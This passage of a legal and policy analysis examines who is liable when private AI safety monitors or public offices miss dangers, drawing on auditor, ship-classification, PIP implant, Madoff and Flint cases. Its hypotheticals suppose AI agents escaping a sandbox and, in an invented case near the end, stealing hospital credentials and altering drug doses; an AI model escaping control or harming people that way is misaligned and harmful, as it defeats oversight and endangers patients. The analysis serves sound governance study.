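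### Whether developers should choose and pay their monitors

The Senate committee's staff warned in 2025 that certifiers competing for business would have a reason to lower their standards. Legislation written since then is meant to limit that incentive. SB 813 lets an IVO charge a developer market rates, but not a fee that depends on the result. The FRONTIER bill would apply the same rule to compliance auditors and leave the detailed rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. It would also require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether IVOs were independent.

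A ban on success fees stops the crudest form of bribery, but a monitor still knows that a harsh report may lose it the next contract. The danger is greater in a small market. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five, so a monitor that offended one could lose about a fifth of its possible customers. If Fathom was right that few organisations are qualified, revoking a monitor's licence would also be difficult, because its customers might have nobody else to hire.

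California's experts suggested that officials could assign monitors to developers. Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding, so that no evaluator depends on a single company. Either approach would weaken the pressure that Saurous described, but assignment seems better because it also removes the developer's power to shop around for a monitor. However, assignment would remove much of the competition that was supposed to make private monitors better than civil servants, and the resulting system would look much like a public inspectorate that hires contractors.

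The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that, with so few developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. The fourth view's best reply is that a private monitor can pay staff more than a government agency can, and hire them faster. Still, somebody in government must be able to recognise a bad monitor. Several groups doubted in 2025 that California's Attorney General had the expertise to judge certifiers, according to the Senate committee's staff. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that either approach depends on proper funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which it describes as widely seen to be understaffed. The version of the FRONTIER bill now before Congress omits the $100 million a year for the centre that, according to King, an earlier draft would have authorised.

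The FRONTIER bill would also give private monitors a decision that is partly about policy. It treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO might therefore have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a devastating cyberattack. American courts protect this sort of policy judgment when officials make it, because they consider it a matter for the political branches. It is hard to see why a company that the developer has chosen should make it instead.

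### Who answers when a monitor misses something

A private monitor is another party that can blame the others. Suppose an IVO reports serious weaknesses in a developer's sandbox, the developer promises to fix them, and agents escape before it does. The developer can say it was following an agreed plan, the IVO can say it gave a clear warning, and the Under Secretary can say that watching the developer was the IVO's job. The bill requires her office to review incident reports from developers, but it doesn't expressly require anyone there to read an IVO's assessments. She could add that duty by regulation.

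Supporters can fairly reply that the paperwork would make the truth easier to find. Each report would carry a date and a responsible person's signature, and no developer could claim that it had never heard of the problem. The state would also still bear some responsibility. If the Under Secretary licensed an IVO that had never submitted a plan, the discretionary function exception probably would not protect the government, because her position would be much like that of the vaccine regulators in *Berkovitz*, who allegedly issued a licence without the required test data.

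The bill gives the IVO much more protection. A licensed IVO would be immune from federal and state claims for losses that resulted from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, so an IVO that was merely careless would not be liable. Claimants would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and they could not demand documents until the IVO had had a chance to get the case dismissed. An IVO that had met its obligations and followed the Under Secretary's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

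The bill also forbids an IVO from knowingly lying in a report, but the fines in that part of the bill apply only to developers. A dishonest IVO would risk losing its licence and perhaps being prosecuted under general federal law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the IVO system at some length but doesn't mention the immunity, which makes the immunity easy to overlook.

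The immunity covers only losses from a catastrophic risk, so the family of a single hospital patient could arguably still sue a careless IVO under state law, while the families of sixty patients killed in one incident could not. Compliance auditors, who are less thorough than IVOs, would get no immunity.

There is a reasonable case for some protection from liability, because a monitor with thirty employees could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and few sensible people might apply for a licence without protection. But a cap on damages or compulsory insurance would solve that problem and still leave victims something to claim. Neither SB 813 nor the FRONTIER bill requires an IVO to carry insurance. If private monitors are supposed to be more accountable than the state, it is strange to excuse their negligence in the worst cases. Even the industry groups that opposed AB 1405 wanted auditors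 to face legal as well as reputational consequences for negligence.

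## How the liability of private monitors compares with that of governments

The FRONTIER bill would give IVOs a special immunity because private monitors ordinarily have none. Neither sovereign immunity nor the discretionary function exception protects a firm that a developer has hired. Even so, careless monitors are often not liable. Courts have been deciding for about a century when auditors, inspectors and certifiers are liable to people who did not hire them, and they have been much more willing to impose liability for injuries than for purely financial losses.

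### The client who paid

A monitor's own client has a contract with it, so the client doesn't need to argue that the monitor owed it reasonable care, but it can still lose. In 1984 the cruise ship *Sundancer* hit a rock off British Columbia and flooded, soon after the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had certified it. ABS is a classification society, a private body that inspects ships against technical rules. The owner sued ABS for $264 million, alleging that it had missed defects that let the water spread.

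A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1993. ABS had charged $85,000, and the judges did not believe either side had meant that fee to buy a guarantee of the whole ship. They also thought a ship's owner was responsible for keeping it seaworthy and could not hand that responsibility over to an inspector.

A frontier developer that sued its evaluator would meet the same objections. If OpenAI had hired an evaluator to check the ExploitGym sandbox and then sued it for missing the flaw in the package server, the evaluator would have replied that OpenAI ran the server and had seen the alerts. The contract would probably also have capped the damages at a multiple of the fee. These limits on the client's claim matter little to the public, since the client is usually the company that caused the harm.

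### Third parties who lost money

In February 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven & Company certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer. They supplied 32 numbered copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders but not knowing which lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1 million, but Stern was insolvent, and someone there had invented more than $700,000 in debts owed by customers. Ultramares, a finance company, lent Stern money after seeing the balance sheet and lost it when Stern collapsed the following January.

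In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that the accountants owed Ultramares no duty of care. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that a thoughtless slip would expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But the court let Ultramares pursue a claim for fraud, because a jury might find that the accountants had no genuine belief in what they certified. An AI monitor that signed a report without running the tests would also risk a fraud claim, even from people it had never heard of.

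*Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992) matters more for AI because it is the leading case in California. Arthur Young, the auditor of Osborne Computer, had approved 1982 accounts that showed a small profit when the company had lost more than $3 million. Investors bought into Osborne expecting it to go public, but it went bankrupt in 1983. The California Supreme Court overturned a jury's award to the investors and held that only the client can sue an auditor for ordinary negligence. Other people can sue over a careless misstatement if the auditor meant to influence them, or a limited group that included them, in a particular kind of transaction.

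The court gave three main reasons. The client controls the accounts, and the auditor only checks them. Sophisticated investors can make their own enquiries or pay for their own audit. Wider liability might also make audits scarcer and more expensive without improving them.

English law limits auditors' liability at least as strictly. Caparo, an industrial group, owned shares in the electrical goods maker Fidelity and bought the rest after reading accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million. Caparo said that Fidelity had actually lost over £400,000. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, either as a member of the public or as a shareholder. A company's yearly audit is meant to help its shareholders as a body oversee the directors, not to help anyone decide which shares to buy.

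A pension fund that bought a developer's shares because an IVO had praised the developer's safety practices would therefore probably lose a suit against the IVO in New York, California or London. A hospital group might win if the monitor had written its report to help the group choose an AI system. Hugging Face would have a weaker claim than Ultramares did, because it lost money without relying on any monitor's report.

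One of the reasons in *Bily*, that third parties can protect themselves, applies poorly to AI. An investor who distrusts an auditor can demand to see the books before investing, but a company that an AI agent may attack next month cannot commission its own inspection of the developer's sandbox. But Cardozo's worry about liability to an indeterminate class is even stronger for AI agents, because they can reach almost any computer.

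### Third parties who were injured

Courts worry less about allowing too many claims when the claimant has been physically injured. In the United States, many injury claims against inspectors rest on section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which covers negligently performing a safety service for someone else. Others rest on what the certifier told the public. In 1966 Zayda Hanberry bought a pair of shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval, and slipped on her kitchen floor. She sued Hearst, the magazine's publisher, alleging that the shoes were dangerously slippery and that Hearst had tested them poorly or not at all.

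In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a California appeals court let the claim go ahead even though Hearst had neither made nor sold the shoes. The court reasoned that Hearst had lent its reputation to the shoes for its own profit and had wanted shoppers to trust the seal.

Hanberry had seen the seal, but the hospital patient in the earlier example would never have read an IVO's report, so a New Jersey case fits her family's claim better. William Snyder caught HIV from a transfusion during heart surgery in 1984. He sued the American Association of Blood Banks, a private body that set standards for blood banks and inspected them, because it had not recommended a screening test that might have kept the infected blood out of the supply. In 1996 the state's supreme court upheld a jury's finding that the association was 30% responsible, even though Snyder had never dealt with it. The association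 argued that it should have some of a regulator's immunity because it did much the same work, but the court refused to grant it immunity.

The English Court of Appeal drew a similar distinction in *Perrett v Collins* (1998). An inspector from the Popular Flying Association had passed a home-built light aircraft as fit to fly, although its gearbox did not suit its propeller. The aircraft crashed on a test flight and injured a passenger. The court held that both the inspector and the association owed the passenger a duty of care, even though they were working under a scheme that the public aviation authority had approved. Joanna Michael's family, by contrast, could not sue the police in negligence.

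The difference makes some sense, because the police had failed to stop a murderer, whereas the inspector had signed a document the aircraft needed to fly lawfully. An AI monitor would be in the inspector's position if developers needed its approval before running a model. SB 813 doesn't require that approval, so a Californian monitor could argue that the developer would have run the model anyway.

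### Ships, cargoes and coastlines

Classification societies resemble IVOs more closely than magazines or flying clubs do. Shipowners choose and pay them, insurers and ports depend on their certificates, and governments delegate inspections to them. Classification societies have mostly escaped liability to third parties.

In February 1986 a crack opened in the hull of the *Nicholas H*, a cargo ship on its way from South America. A surveyor for the Japanese society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai recommended proper repairs in a dry dock, but the owners objected to the cost and he let the ship sail on with temporary welding. The welds failed and the ship sank within days, with a cargo worth about $6.2 million. Maritime law capped the owners' liability at roughly $500,000, so the cargo owners sued the society for the rest.

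In *The Nicholas H* (1995), the House of Lords ruled for the classification society by four to one, even though it assumed that the surveyor had been careless and the loss was physical. Lord Steyn said that international rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, who insured themselves accordingly. Allowing claims against the society would disrupt that division and add another layer of insurance. He also thought that societies work to keep everyone at sea safe, and might refuse to inspect the riskiest ships if they could be sued. Lord Lloyd dissented because he thought it was a simple case in which the surveyor had failed to keep a dangerous ship in port when he could have.

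The main argument in *The Nicholas H* would be weak in a case about AI, because no treaty divides the risk between developers and hospitals, and patients do not insure themselves against runaway agents at agreed rates. The argument that liability might lead monitors to refuse the riskiest clients is stronger, because those developers most need monitoring.

The tanker *Prestige* broke in two off north-western Spain in November 2002 and spilled more than 60,000 tonnes of fuel oil. Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), the classification society that had certified the ship, for about $1 billion. Spain's evidence included a former captain's claim that he had faxed ABS a warning about the ship's condition that summer, which ABS denied receiving. In 2012 a federal appeals court in New York ruled for ABS because Spain had too little evidence that ABS had been reckless. The court did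 not decide whether a classification society owes a coastal state any duty.

French courts were harsher after the tanker *Erika* sank off Brittany in 1999. They convicted the Italian classification society Rina of a pollution offence for carelessly renewing the ship's certificate, and held it liable for damages along with the oil company Total and others.

### A private certifier in the breast implant scandal

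The best comparison of public and private monitors comes from a fraud whose victims sued one of each. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, made silicone breast implants. From October 2002 it filled many of them with a cheap industrial gel instead of the approved gel from NuSil, an American supplier. Perhaps 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries received PIP implants, according to Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling*.

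EU law required PIP to hire a notified body, a private company that a member state has authorised to check whether products meet EU standards. PIP chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. Its auditors visited about once a year, with notice. Before each visit PIP's staff hid the drums of industrial gel, and they kept purchases of it out of the computer records. But they did not falsify the records for the approved gel, which showed that PIP had bought none in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation. The auditors had checked the purchasing department but did not notice the discrepancy.

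PIP went into liquidation on 30 March 2010, so its victims looked for somebody else to sue. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed in 2012, sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, and the German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body has to do. In *Schmitt* (Case C-219/15, 2017), the Court gave each side something:

- A notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read a manufacturer's business records.
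- If it has evidence that a device may not comply with the rules, it must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.
- The EU rules are meant to protect patients, but national law decides when a careless notified body owes them damages.

On damages, the Court followed its reasoning in *Peter Paul*. Wery's *Dispositif médical non conforme* (2017) stresses that the manufacturer remains primarily liable. Schmitt lost because the German courts found no warning signs that TÜV had ignored. In another case in 2020, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that a notified body could owe damages if it had ignored such signs.

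French courts took longer and reversed one another. In November 2013, a court in Toulon held TÜV liable in a case in which about 1,600 women and half a dozen distributors sought more than €50 million, according to DW's *TÜV liable in PIP trial* (2013). TÜV paid €5.8 million in advance compensation. An appeals court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015, and the women faced having to repay the money, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018, according to Medical Xpress' *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants* (2018).

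A second, larger case had begun in the meantime. In February 2021 the appeals court in Aix changed its view of TÜV and upheld advance payments of €3,000 each to 13,456 women, a total of about €40 million. It rejected the claims of another 6,205 because their documents did not show that they had received the model TÜV had certified, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). In May 2021 a Paris court also found TÜV negligent.

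In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the findings of fault in both cases. In *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), it agreed that the missing gel purchases and repeated problems with sterilisation and complaints called for a surprise visit by September 2006 at the latest. Such a visit would have revealed the drums, because PIP hid them only when it knew the auditors were coming. TÜV could not excuse itself by saying it had checked only samples.

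The same judgment held TÜV's French subsidiary liable separately. Its auditors had played down the problems they found and recommended keeping the certification. The subsidiary had also grown steadily closer to PIP and set the fee that PIP paid the German parent. The case strongly supports critics of letting AI developers choose their monitors.

Claimants did not have to live in the EU, because patients elsewhere also trusted the European safety mark. They did not have to be patients either. A Romanian distributor received an initial €3,000 for damage to its reputation, a purely financial loss for which it would probably have received nothing under *Caparo*.

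TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stresses that the criminal courts treated TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud, and that TÜV's job was to check procedures, not to test implants. Both points are fair, but a firm can be the victim of a fraud that it carelessly failed to notice. The Cour de cassation found mistakes in how the lower courts had dated TÜV's responsibility, so it sent much of the litigation, including the advance payments upheld in Aix, to a court in Lyon.

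The payments to each woman have been modest and very slow to arrive. Thirteen women won an average of €16,555 in early 2023, according to The Star's *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). In January 2026, nearly sixteen years after the fraud came to light, the Toulon court awarded 371 women, most of them British, final sums of €6,000 to €47,000. Their lawyer expected further rulings over the following two years, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*.

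### The public regulator in the same scandal

France's medicines agency, then called AFSSAPS, collected reports of failed medical devices and could suspend sales, but it did not certify implants. Its role was therefore much more like that of an office that receives AI incident reports.

Until 2007, surgeons sent the agency 6 to 12 reports a year about PIP implants. In 2008 they sent 34. In April and August 2009 the agency analysed the increase and concluded that PIP's failure rate was still similar to its competitors'. On 26 October a surgeon told the agency about 13 ruined PIP implants. On 26 November it received a letter denouncing the company, with photographs of drums that did not contain the approved gel. The agency questioned PIP on 18 December and asked twice more for information. It inspected the factory in mid-March 2010 and suspended sales on 29 March.

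Some lower courts thought the state had responded too slowly. In January 2019, a court in Montreuil held the state liable for failing to investigate properly between April and December 2009, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. A court in Besançon awarded €3,000 to a woman who had received PIP implants on 30 November 2009, four days after the letter with the photographs arrived.

The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled on two such claims on 16 November 2020. In *N° 431159* (2020), it held that the state must pay for any fault by the agency that directly causes harm. Victims need not prove gross fault, although they must in French cases about bank supervision. But the court rejected the claim of a woman who had received her implants in 2006, because the agency had no reason for suspicion then.

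In *N° 437600* (2020), the Conseil d'État also overturned the award from Besançon and sent the case back, holding that the agency had not been careless in waiting until 18 December to question PIP. Lantero, a French public law scholar, concludes that the court accepted the easier standard of fault but closed off the route to compensation that some lower courts had opened for PIP's victims.

Both monitors faced a test of ordinary fault, so immunity does not explain this result. TÜV lost because it had been inside the factory and had access to records that exposed the fraud. The agency won because it had seen only injury reports, which looked normal until late 2009. That reasoning is persuasive for the woman with the 2006 implants but less so for the patient in Besançon. Three weeks may be a reasonable time to check an accusation, but the agency could have sent hospitals a cautious, temporary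 warning in the meantime.

The agency also benefited from TÜV's mistakes. The Conseil d'État noted that TÜV had kept renewing its certificates and had not alerted officials to any suspicions. Similarly, under the FRONTIER bill, a careless IVO that repeatedly sent the Under Secretary favourable reports would give her a good defence, while being largely immune itself.

### How contracts, caps and insurance move the loss

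A monitor can limit its liability to a client by contract, but the contract usually does not limit its liability to people who never agreed to it. English law also forbids businesses to exclude liability for death or injury caused by their negligence. A monitor might ask the developer for an indemnity, a promise to cover whatever the monitor has to pay other people. An indemnity protects the monitor only while the developer can pay, and victims are most likely to sue the monitor when the developer is bankrupt.

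Legislatures sometimes cap liability themselves, as Germany does for negligent auditors. After Wirecard collapsed, Germany raised the cap for audits of companies with listed securities from €4 million to €16 million, and removed it where the auditor was grossly negligent. This combination suits AI monitors quite well, because a small firm could insure against ordinary mistakes but would face unlimited liability for ignoring an obvious danger.

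Insurance matters at least as much as the rules on fault. PIP's insurer, Allianz, tried and failed to have its policies declared void on the grounds that PIP had deceived it. It complained to Le Quotidien du Médecin that the authorities had obliged it to insure the company. An appeals court later made Allianz cover 29 women but rejected the claims of two who had been operated on in Italy and Canada, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The policy applied only in France, and in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law did not forbid this restriction. An AI developer's policy could have a similar limit, which would be a serious problem for victims of an agent that works across borders.

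The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies, which will check certain high-risk AI systems, to carry suitable liability insurance unless their member state accepts the liability. The Act has no such rule for firms that evaluate frontier models.

### When a private monitor can borrow the state's immunity

A monitor that works for a government may argue that it should share the government's protection. The ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio 98*, which sailed under Panama's flag, sank in the Red Sea in February 2006 and killed more than 1,000 people. Survivors and relatives sued Rina in Genoa, where it is based. Rina replied that it had certified the ferry on Panama's behalf and therefore shared Panama's immunity from Italian courts.

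The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in *LG v Rina* (Case C-641/18, 2020). It held that a private body acting for a state shares the state's immunity from foreign courts only if it exercised public powers, meaning powers that private people do not have. Rina had checked a ship against technical rules set by Panama and appeared to have no such powers, although the Court left the final assessment to the Italian judges. The ruling made it possible for the courts to hear the families' claim, but did not decide whether Rina owed them anything.

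An IVO would probably fail this test too, because it would only inspect and report, and only the Secretary of Commerce could order a model shut down. A private firm might pass if a government let it make that decision.

A statute can also extend immunity to private organisations that work for a state. In the *Sundancer* case, ABS had issued some of the ship's safety certificates for the Bahamas. Bahamian law protected people who did such work in good faith, and the American judges applied that protection. Without a statute, American contractors have less protection. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), which concerned unwanted texts from a firm recruiting for the Navy, the Supreme Court held that contractors do not share the government's full immunity. They have a defence only if they did what the government lawfully told them to do. An IVO that designed its own tests would find that hard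 to show, though it might point out that the Under Secretary had approved its plan.

Hiring a contractor can also protect the government. The Federal Tort Claims Act does not cover contractors' negligence. If a federal agency paid a private laboratory to read incident reports and the laboratory lost one, the hospital patient's family generally could not sue the United States for the laboratory's mistake. Their compensation would depend on whether the laboratory was solvent and whether it had a defence of its own.

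German law avoids this gap for compulsory roadworthiness inspections of cars. An engineer from a private testing company exercises state power when he carries out an inspection, so the state, rather than his employer, is liable for his negligence. Other branches of the TÜV Rheinland group do these inspections. The group can therefore be sued as a private company over an implant, while the state is liable if one of the group's engineers negligently inspects a car's brakes. Legislators who license AI monitors could choose either model, but they should make sure that someone is liable to the victim.

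### Public and private monitors compared

The table shows the usual position in each case.

| Monitor | Who can claim a duty of care or its equivalent? | Standard of fault | Immunities | Caps on damages | Who pays in the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agency | People to whom a private person would owe a duty under state law | Negligence | Discretionary function exception, among others | No general federal cap | Taxpayers, usually through a central Treasury fund |
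| California agency | People whom a specific mandatory duty is meant to protect | Failure to use reasonable diligence | Discretionary decisions and many safety inspections | No general cap | State taxpayers |
| British public body | Few people, unless it made matters worse or took responsibility for them | Negligence; bad faith for financial regulators | Statutory immunity for financial regulators | None in negligence; human rights awards are small | Taxpayers, or the firms that fund the regulator |
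| French medicines agency | Anyone it directly harms | Any fault | None in the PIP cases | None | Taxpayers |
| European AI Office | People to whom the broken rule gives rights | Sufficiently serious breach | None in the EU's own courts | None | The EU budget |
| Financial auditor | The client, and others the report was meant to influence | Negligence; fraud towards everyone else | None | Contract; statute in some countries | The auditor and its insurer |
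| Product certifier | The client, and often people the product injures | Negligence | None, unless it exercises state power | Contract, against the client only | The certifier and its insurer |
| Classification society | The client; seldom cargo owners or coastal states | Negligence; perhaps recklessness towards coastal states | A state's immunity, if it exercises public powers or a statute grants it | Contract | Mostly the insurers of ships and cargoes |
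| IVO under California's SB 813 | Untested; probably as for a product certifier | Probably negligence | None in the act | Contract, against the client only | The IVO and any insurer it has |
| IVO under the FRONTIER bill, for catastrophic losses | Only people killed or seriously injured | Wilful misconduct | Immunity from all other claims | None in the bill | The developer if it is solvent, and otherwise mostly the victims |

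## Whether courts can tell a broken duty from a policy choice and trace harm to it

Supporters of damages for broken duties assume that judges can tell an official who ignored an instruction from one who made a policy choice, and can work out what would have happened if the official had obeyed. Opponents doubt both assumptions. American courts have tested the first in two recent disputes over agencies that had plenty of warning. The government has won every reported case in one and has so far lost most of the important rulings in the other, mainly because Congress wrote the two agencies' instructions differently.

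### The SEC and Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran an enormous Ponzi scheme, paying old investors with new investors' money, until it collapsed in 2008. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, had received detailed complaints about him since 1992 and had examined or investigated him five times. In a report that Judge Stark quoted in *Baer v. United States* (2013), the SEC's inspector general concluded that staff "never took the necessary and basic steps" to find out whether Madoff was misrepresenting his trading. If they had, they could have caught him well before he confessed.

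Investors who sued the government over this lost, despite having about as much evidence of incompetence as any claimant could hope for. Their lawyers searched the SEC's procedures for a broken rule and argued that staff must check trades with a third party, open investigations promptly, write closing reports and log their work in a tracking system. Stark found that the lawyers had mostly supplied the word "must" themselves. The inspector general had called a closing report "good practice", and the statute on sharing information directed the SEC to share it "as appropriate".

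The investors did find one rule with "shall" in it, which required employees to act impartially. They alleged that the SEC had gone easy on Madoff because he was prominent on Wall Street. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that improper connections had influenced the staff's work. The judges in *Baer* held that the rule limited how officials used their discretion but did not require any particular step, so the discretionary function exception still applied.

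In *Molchatsky et al v. United States Of America*, another of the Madoff suits, the government argued that staffing a case and choosing which leads to pursue are classic discretionary judgments. The appeals court in New York agreed, though it made clear that it disliked the SEC's conduct. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2014) also ruled for the government when victims of a fraud run through the Stanford group of companies sued over the SEC's negligence.

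An AI monitor that received eight warnings about a developer and investigated them all badly would therefore probably not be liable under federal law.

### The EPA and Flint's water

In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began drawing water from the Flint River. The city did not add corrosion-control treatment, which keeps old pipes from leaching lead, and the state's environment department did not require it. The 2020 opinion in *In re Flint Water Cases*, by Judge Judith Levy of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, traces what the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) learned next.

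Early in 2015 a Flint resident, LeeAnn Walters, contacted the EPA about her tap water, which contained 104 parts per billion of lead against a limit of 15. State officials assured the EPA on 27 February that Flint had a corrosion control programme, then admitted on 24 April that it had none. On 24 June an EPA manager, Miguel Del Toral, listed five violations of the drinking water rules in an interim report. The city had people run their taps before collecting samples, which he described to colleagues as "flushing away the evidence before measuring it".

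The EPA had the authority and enough information to issue an emergency order as early as June 2015, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2016). It spent that summer emailing and telephoning the state and offering technical help, and did not issue the order until 21 January 2016.

Flint's residents sued under two provisions of the Safe Drinking Water Act. Under Section 1431, the EPA "may" use emergency power when state and local authorities have not protected the public. Section 1414 applies once the EPA finds that a water system is breaking the rules and notifies the state. If the state has not begun appropriate enforcement within thirty days, the EPA "shall" issue an order or sue. Congress changed "may" to "shall" in Section 1414 and added the thirty-day limit in 1986.

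The government argued that even section 1414 left the EPA a choice, since it could either issue an order or file a lawsuit. Judge Levy answered with a hypothetical statute that requires an agency facing grave danger to take option A or option B. The agency may choose between them, but it is not exercising discretion if it picks option C, which Congress never offered. The government also argued that the EPA had never made the finding that starts the thirty days, because the lead rule was ambiguous. Levy thought Del Toral's report was enough to leave that question open.

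Judge Linda Parker, who has a parallel group of cases in the same court, decided in 2019 that section 1414 was discretionary. She changed her mind in January 2025, in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *In re FTCA Flint Water Cases*. In an earlier appeal, the families of dead miners argued that federal inspectors should have found safety violations in a mine. They lost because deciding whether there is a violation takes judgment. The people of Flint instead alleged that the EPA had already found the violations and then failed to do what the statute required.

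This line is workable, and it explains why the Madoff investors lost. They complained that the SEC never found the fraud, and even if it had, no rule specified exactly what it had to do next. The drawback is that an agency can avoid liability by never recording its findings.

Both judges also held that the exception did not protect the EPA's failure to use its emergency power. They accepted that the power was discretionary but found that the EPA's decisions rested on scientific and professional judgment, not on public policy. This holding is easier to attack, because the government had evidence that officials discussed how and when to step in, and deference to a state agency sounds very much like policy. Judge Parker replied that Congress had already weighed federalism when it wrote the Act. That is convincing for section 1414, where Congress set a date for federal intervention, but much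 less so for section 1431, where it set none.

The litigation continues. In September 2025 a judge let nine of eleven test claimants proceed with a suit for $722.4 million (Mealey's, *Judge Declines To Nix Flint Tort Claims*, 2025). The judge also ruled that the government's inaction had increased the risk of contamination (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Loses Third Bid to Escape Liability for Flint Water Crisis*, 2025). In January 2026 the government failed to get children's claims dismissed under the Act's misrepresentation exclusion, which is encouraging for people whom a monitor falsely reassures (Mealey's, *Judge Rebuffs Government's Bid To Dismiss Flint Lead Contamination Lawsuit*, 2026).

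A test trial without a jury ended in March 2026 after more than a month, and the two sides then filed hundreds of pages of proposed findings (Dorsey, *EPA, Flint Plaintiffs Clash Over Facts After Bellwether Trial*, 2026). By early April a judge had let the government appeal the rulings on the discretionary function exception and on private liability to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan (Mealey's, *Judge Says Government May Appeal Rulings In Flint Water FTCA Lawsuit*, 2026). In September Parker was still deciding which expert could testify about one of the children (Law360, *Judge Allows Expert Swap in Flint Water Crisis FTCA Case*, 2026). There seems to have been no verdict or Sixth Circuit decision by early December. The Flint rulings therefore come from two trial judges, and an appeals court could still overturn them.

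### An invented case: three weeks unread

In a hypothetical case, a developer reports to the public office that one of its agents escaped from an internal test and obtained staff credentials for a hospital group, and it names the group. The developer does not warn the hospitals itself because it assumes the office will, but nobody there opens the report. Three weeks later, an agent uses the credentials to get into the hospitals' drug-dispensing system and changes the doses, and forty patients suffer serious injuries.

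If Congress had passed the FRONTIER bill, the patients' claim under federal law would start well. The bill counts an escape as an incident even if nobody is hurt, and the Under Secretary's duty to review a report begins when the report arrives. No official has to find anything first, so in that respect the duty is clearer than the one in Flint.

But the bill has nothing like the thirty-day limit, so the government would call the delay a staffing decision, as in the Madoff cases. That argument should succeed if an official had looked at a list and ranked this report low. If the report sat in an inbox that nobody had remembered to check, the patients could argue that no one had made a choice, though the appeals court in Atlanta might still protect the government.

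An internal rule would help the patients if it was strict enough to leave staff no choice. "Staff must open every report within one working day" would probably be strict enough, but "Staff should normally open reports promptly" would not, judging by the Madoff cases. Levy also gave little weight to an EPA guidance document that seemed to set out when officials should use their emergency power.

The patients also need an ordinary negligence claim under local law, probably that of the District of Columbia. Their best fact is that the developer assumed the office would warn the hospitals, which shows that somebody relied on the office. Without that fact, a court that followed *Patentas* would say that the office had left the patients no worse off. The claim could well survive an early motion to dismiss if the office simply forgot the report.

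**California.** Nobody had been hurt when the developer sent its report, so the loss of control was not yet reportable under state law. Unless the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the statute describes, the office could first argue that its duty to review the report never arose. Federal officials would not have this argument. The patients would have good grounds to reply that an office can't know whether a report falls outside its duty until somebody has read it.

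If the court accepts that answer, opening the report looks like a mandatory duty that calls for almost no judgment. The state could still avoid liability by proving reasonable diligence. A log of hundreds of reports and a sensible system for sorting them would help considerably to prove it. The state would also argue that the review exists to inform the legislature, not to protect patients, and the yearly summary gives that argument some support. The patients have a real but less than even chance of winning.

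In New York, this claim would almost certainly fail, and more evidence would hardly help. The office never spoke to the patients, promised them anything or took charge of the incident, so it owed them no special duty. The result might be different if the hospital group had called the office to ask about suspicious logins and an official had told it to wait for advice that never came. The patients would then have to persuade the court that a promise to their hospital counted as a promise to them.

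**The EU.** The AI Office would receive a report about a model under Article 55, which doesn't require the Office to do anything specific in response, so it would have broken no duty. If the report instead concerned a high-risk system and reached a national authority after the postponed rules had taken effect, the authority would be two weeks past its seven-day deadline by the day of the attack. But stolen credentials alone are probably not a "serious incident", so the deadline might not apply. Even if an earlier injury had triggered the deadline, the patients would still need to show that the rule gave them individual rights, which the man who sued over air quality in Paris could not do.

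### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose an official read the report on the day it arrived and decided to do nothing. The office has done all that the American statutes require, and the patients can challenge only the decision not to act. In California, *Guzman* is an obstacle to inferring a duty to warn. In federal court, the patients could use the Flint judges' reasoning to argue that the official made a technical error about what the agent could do. That argument might succeed if he misread the report, but probably not if he weighed the danger against the need to keep reports secret.

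This result is odd because most people would think worse of an official who read the warning and ignored it than of one who never saw it. Human rights law is closer to that intuition, since reading the report proves that the state knew of the danger. Under American law, an office that feared lawsuits would best protect itself by skimming every report when it arrives and making no promises.

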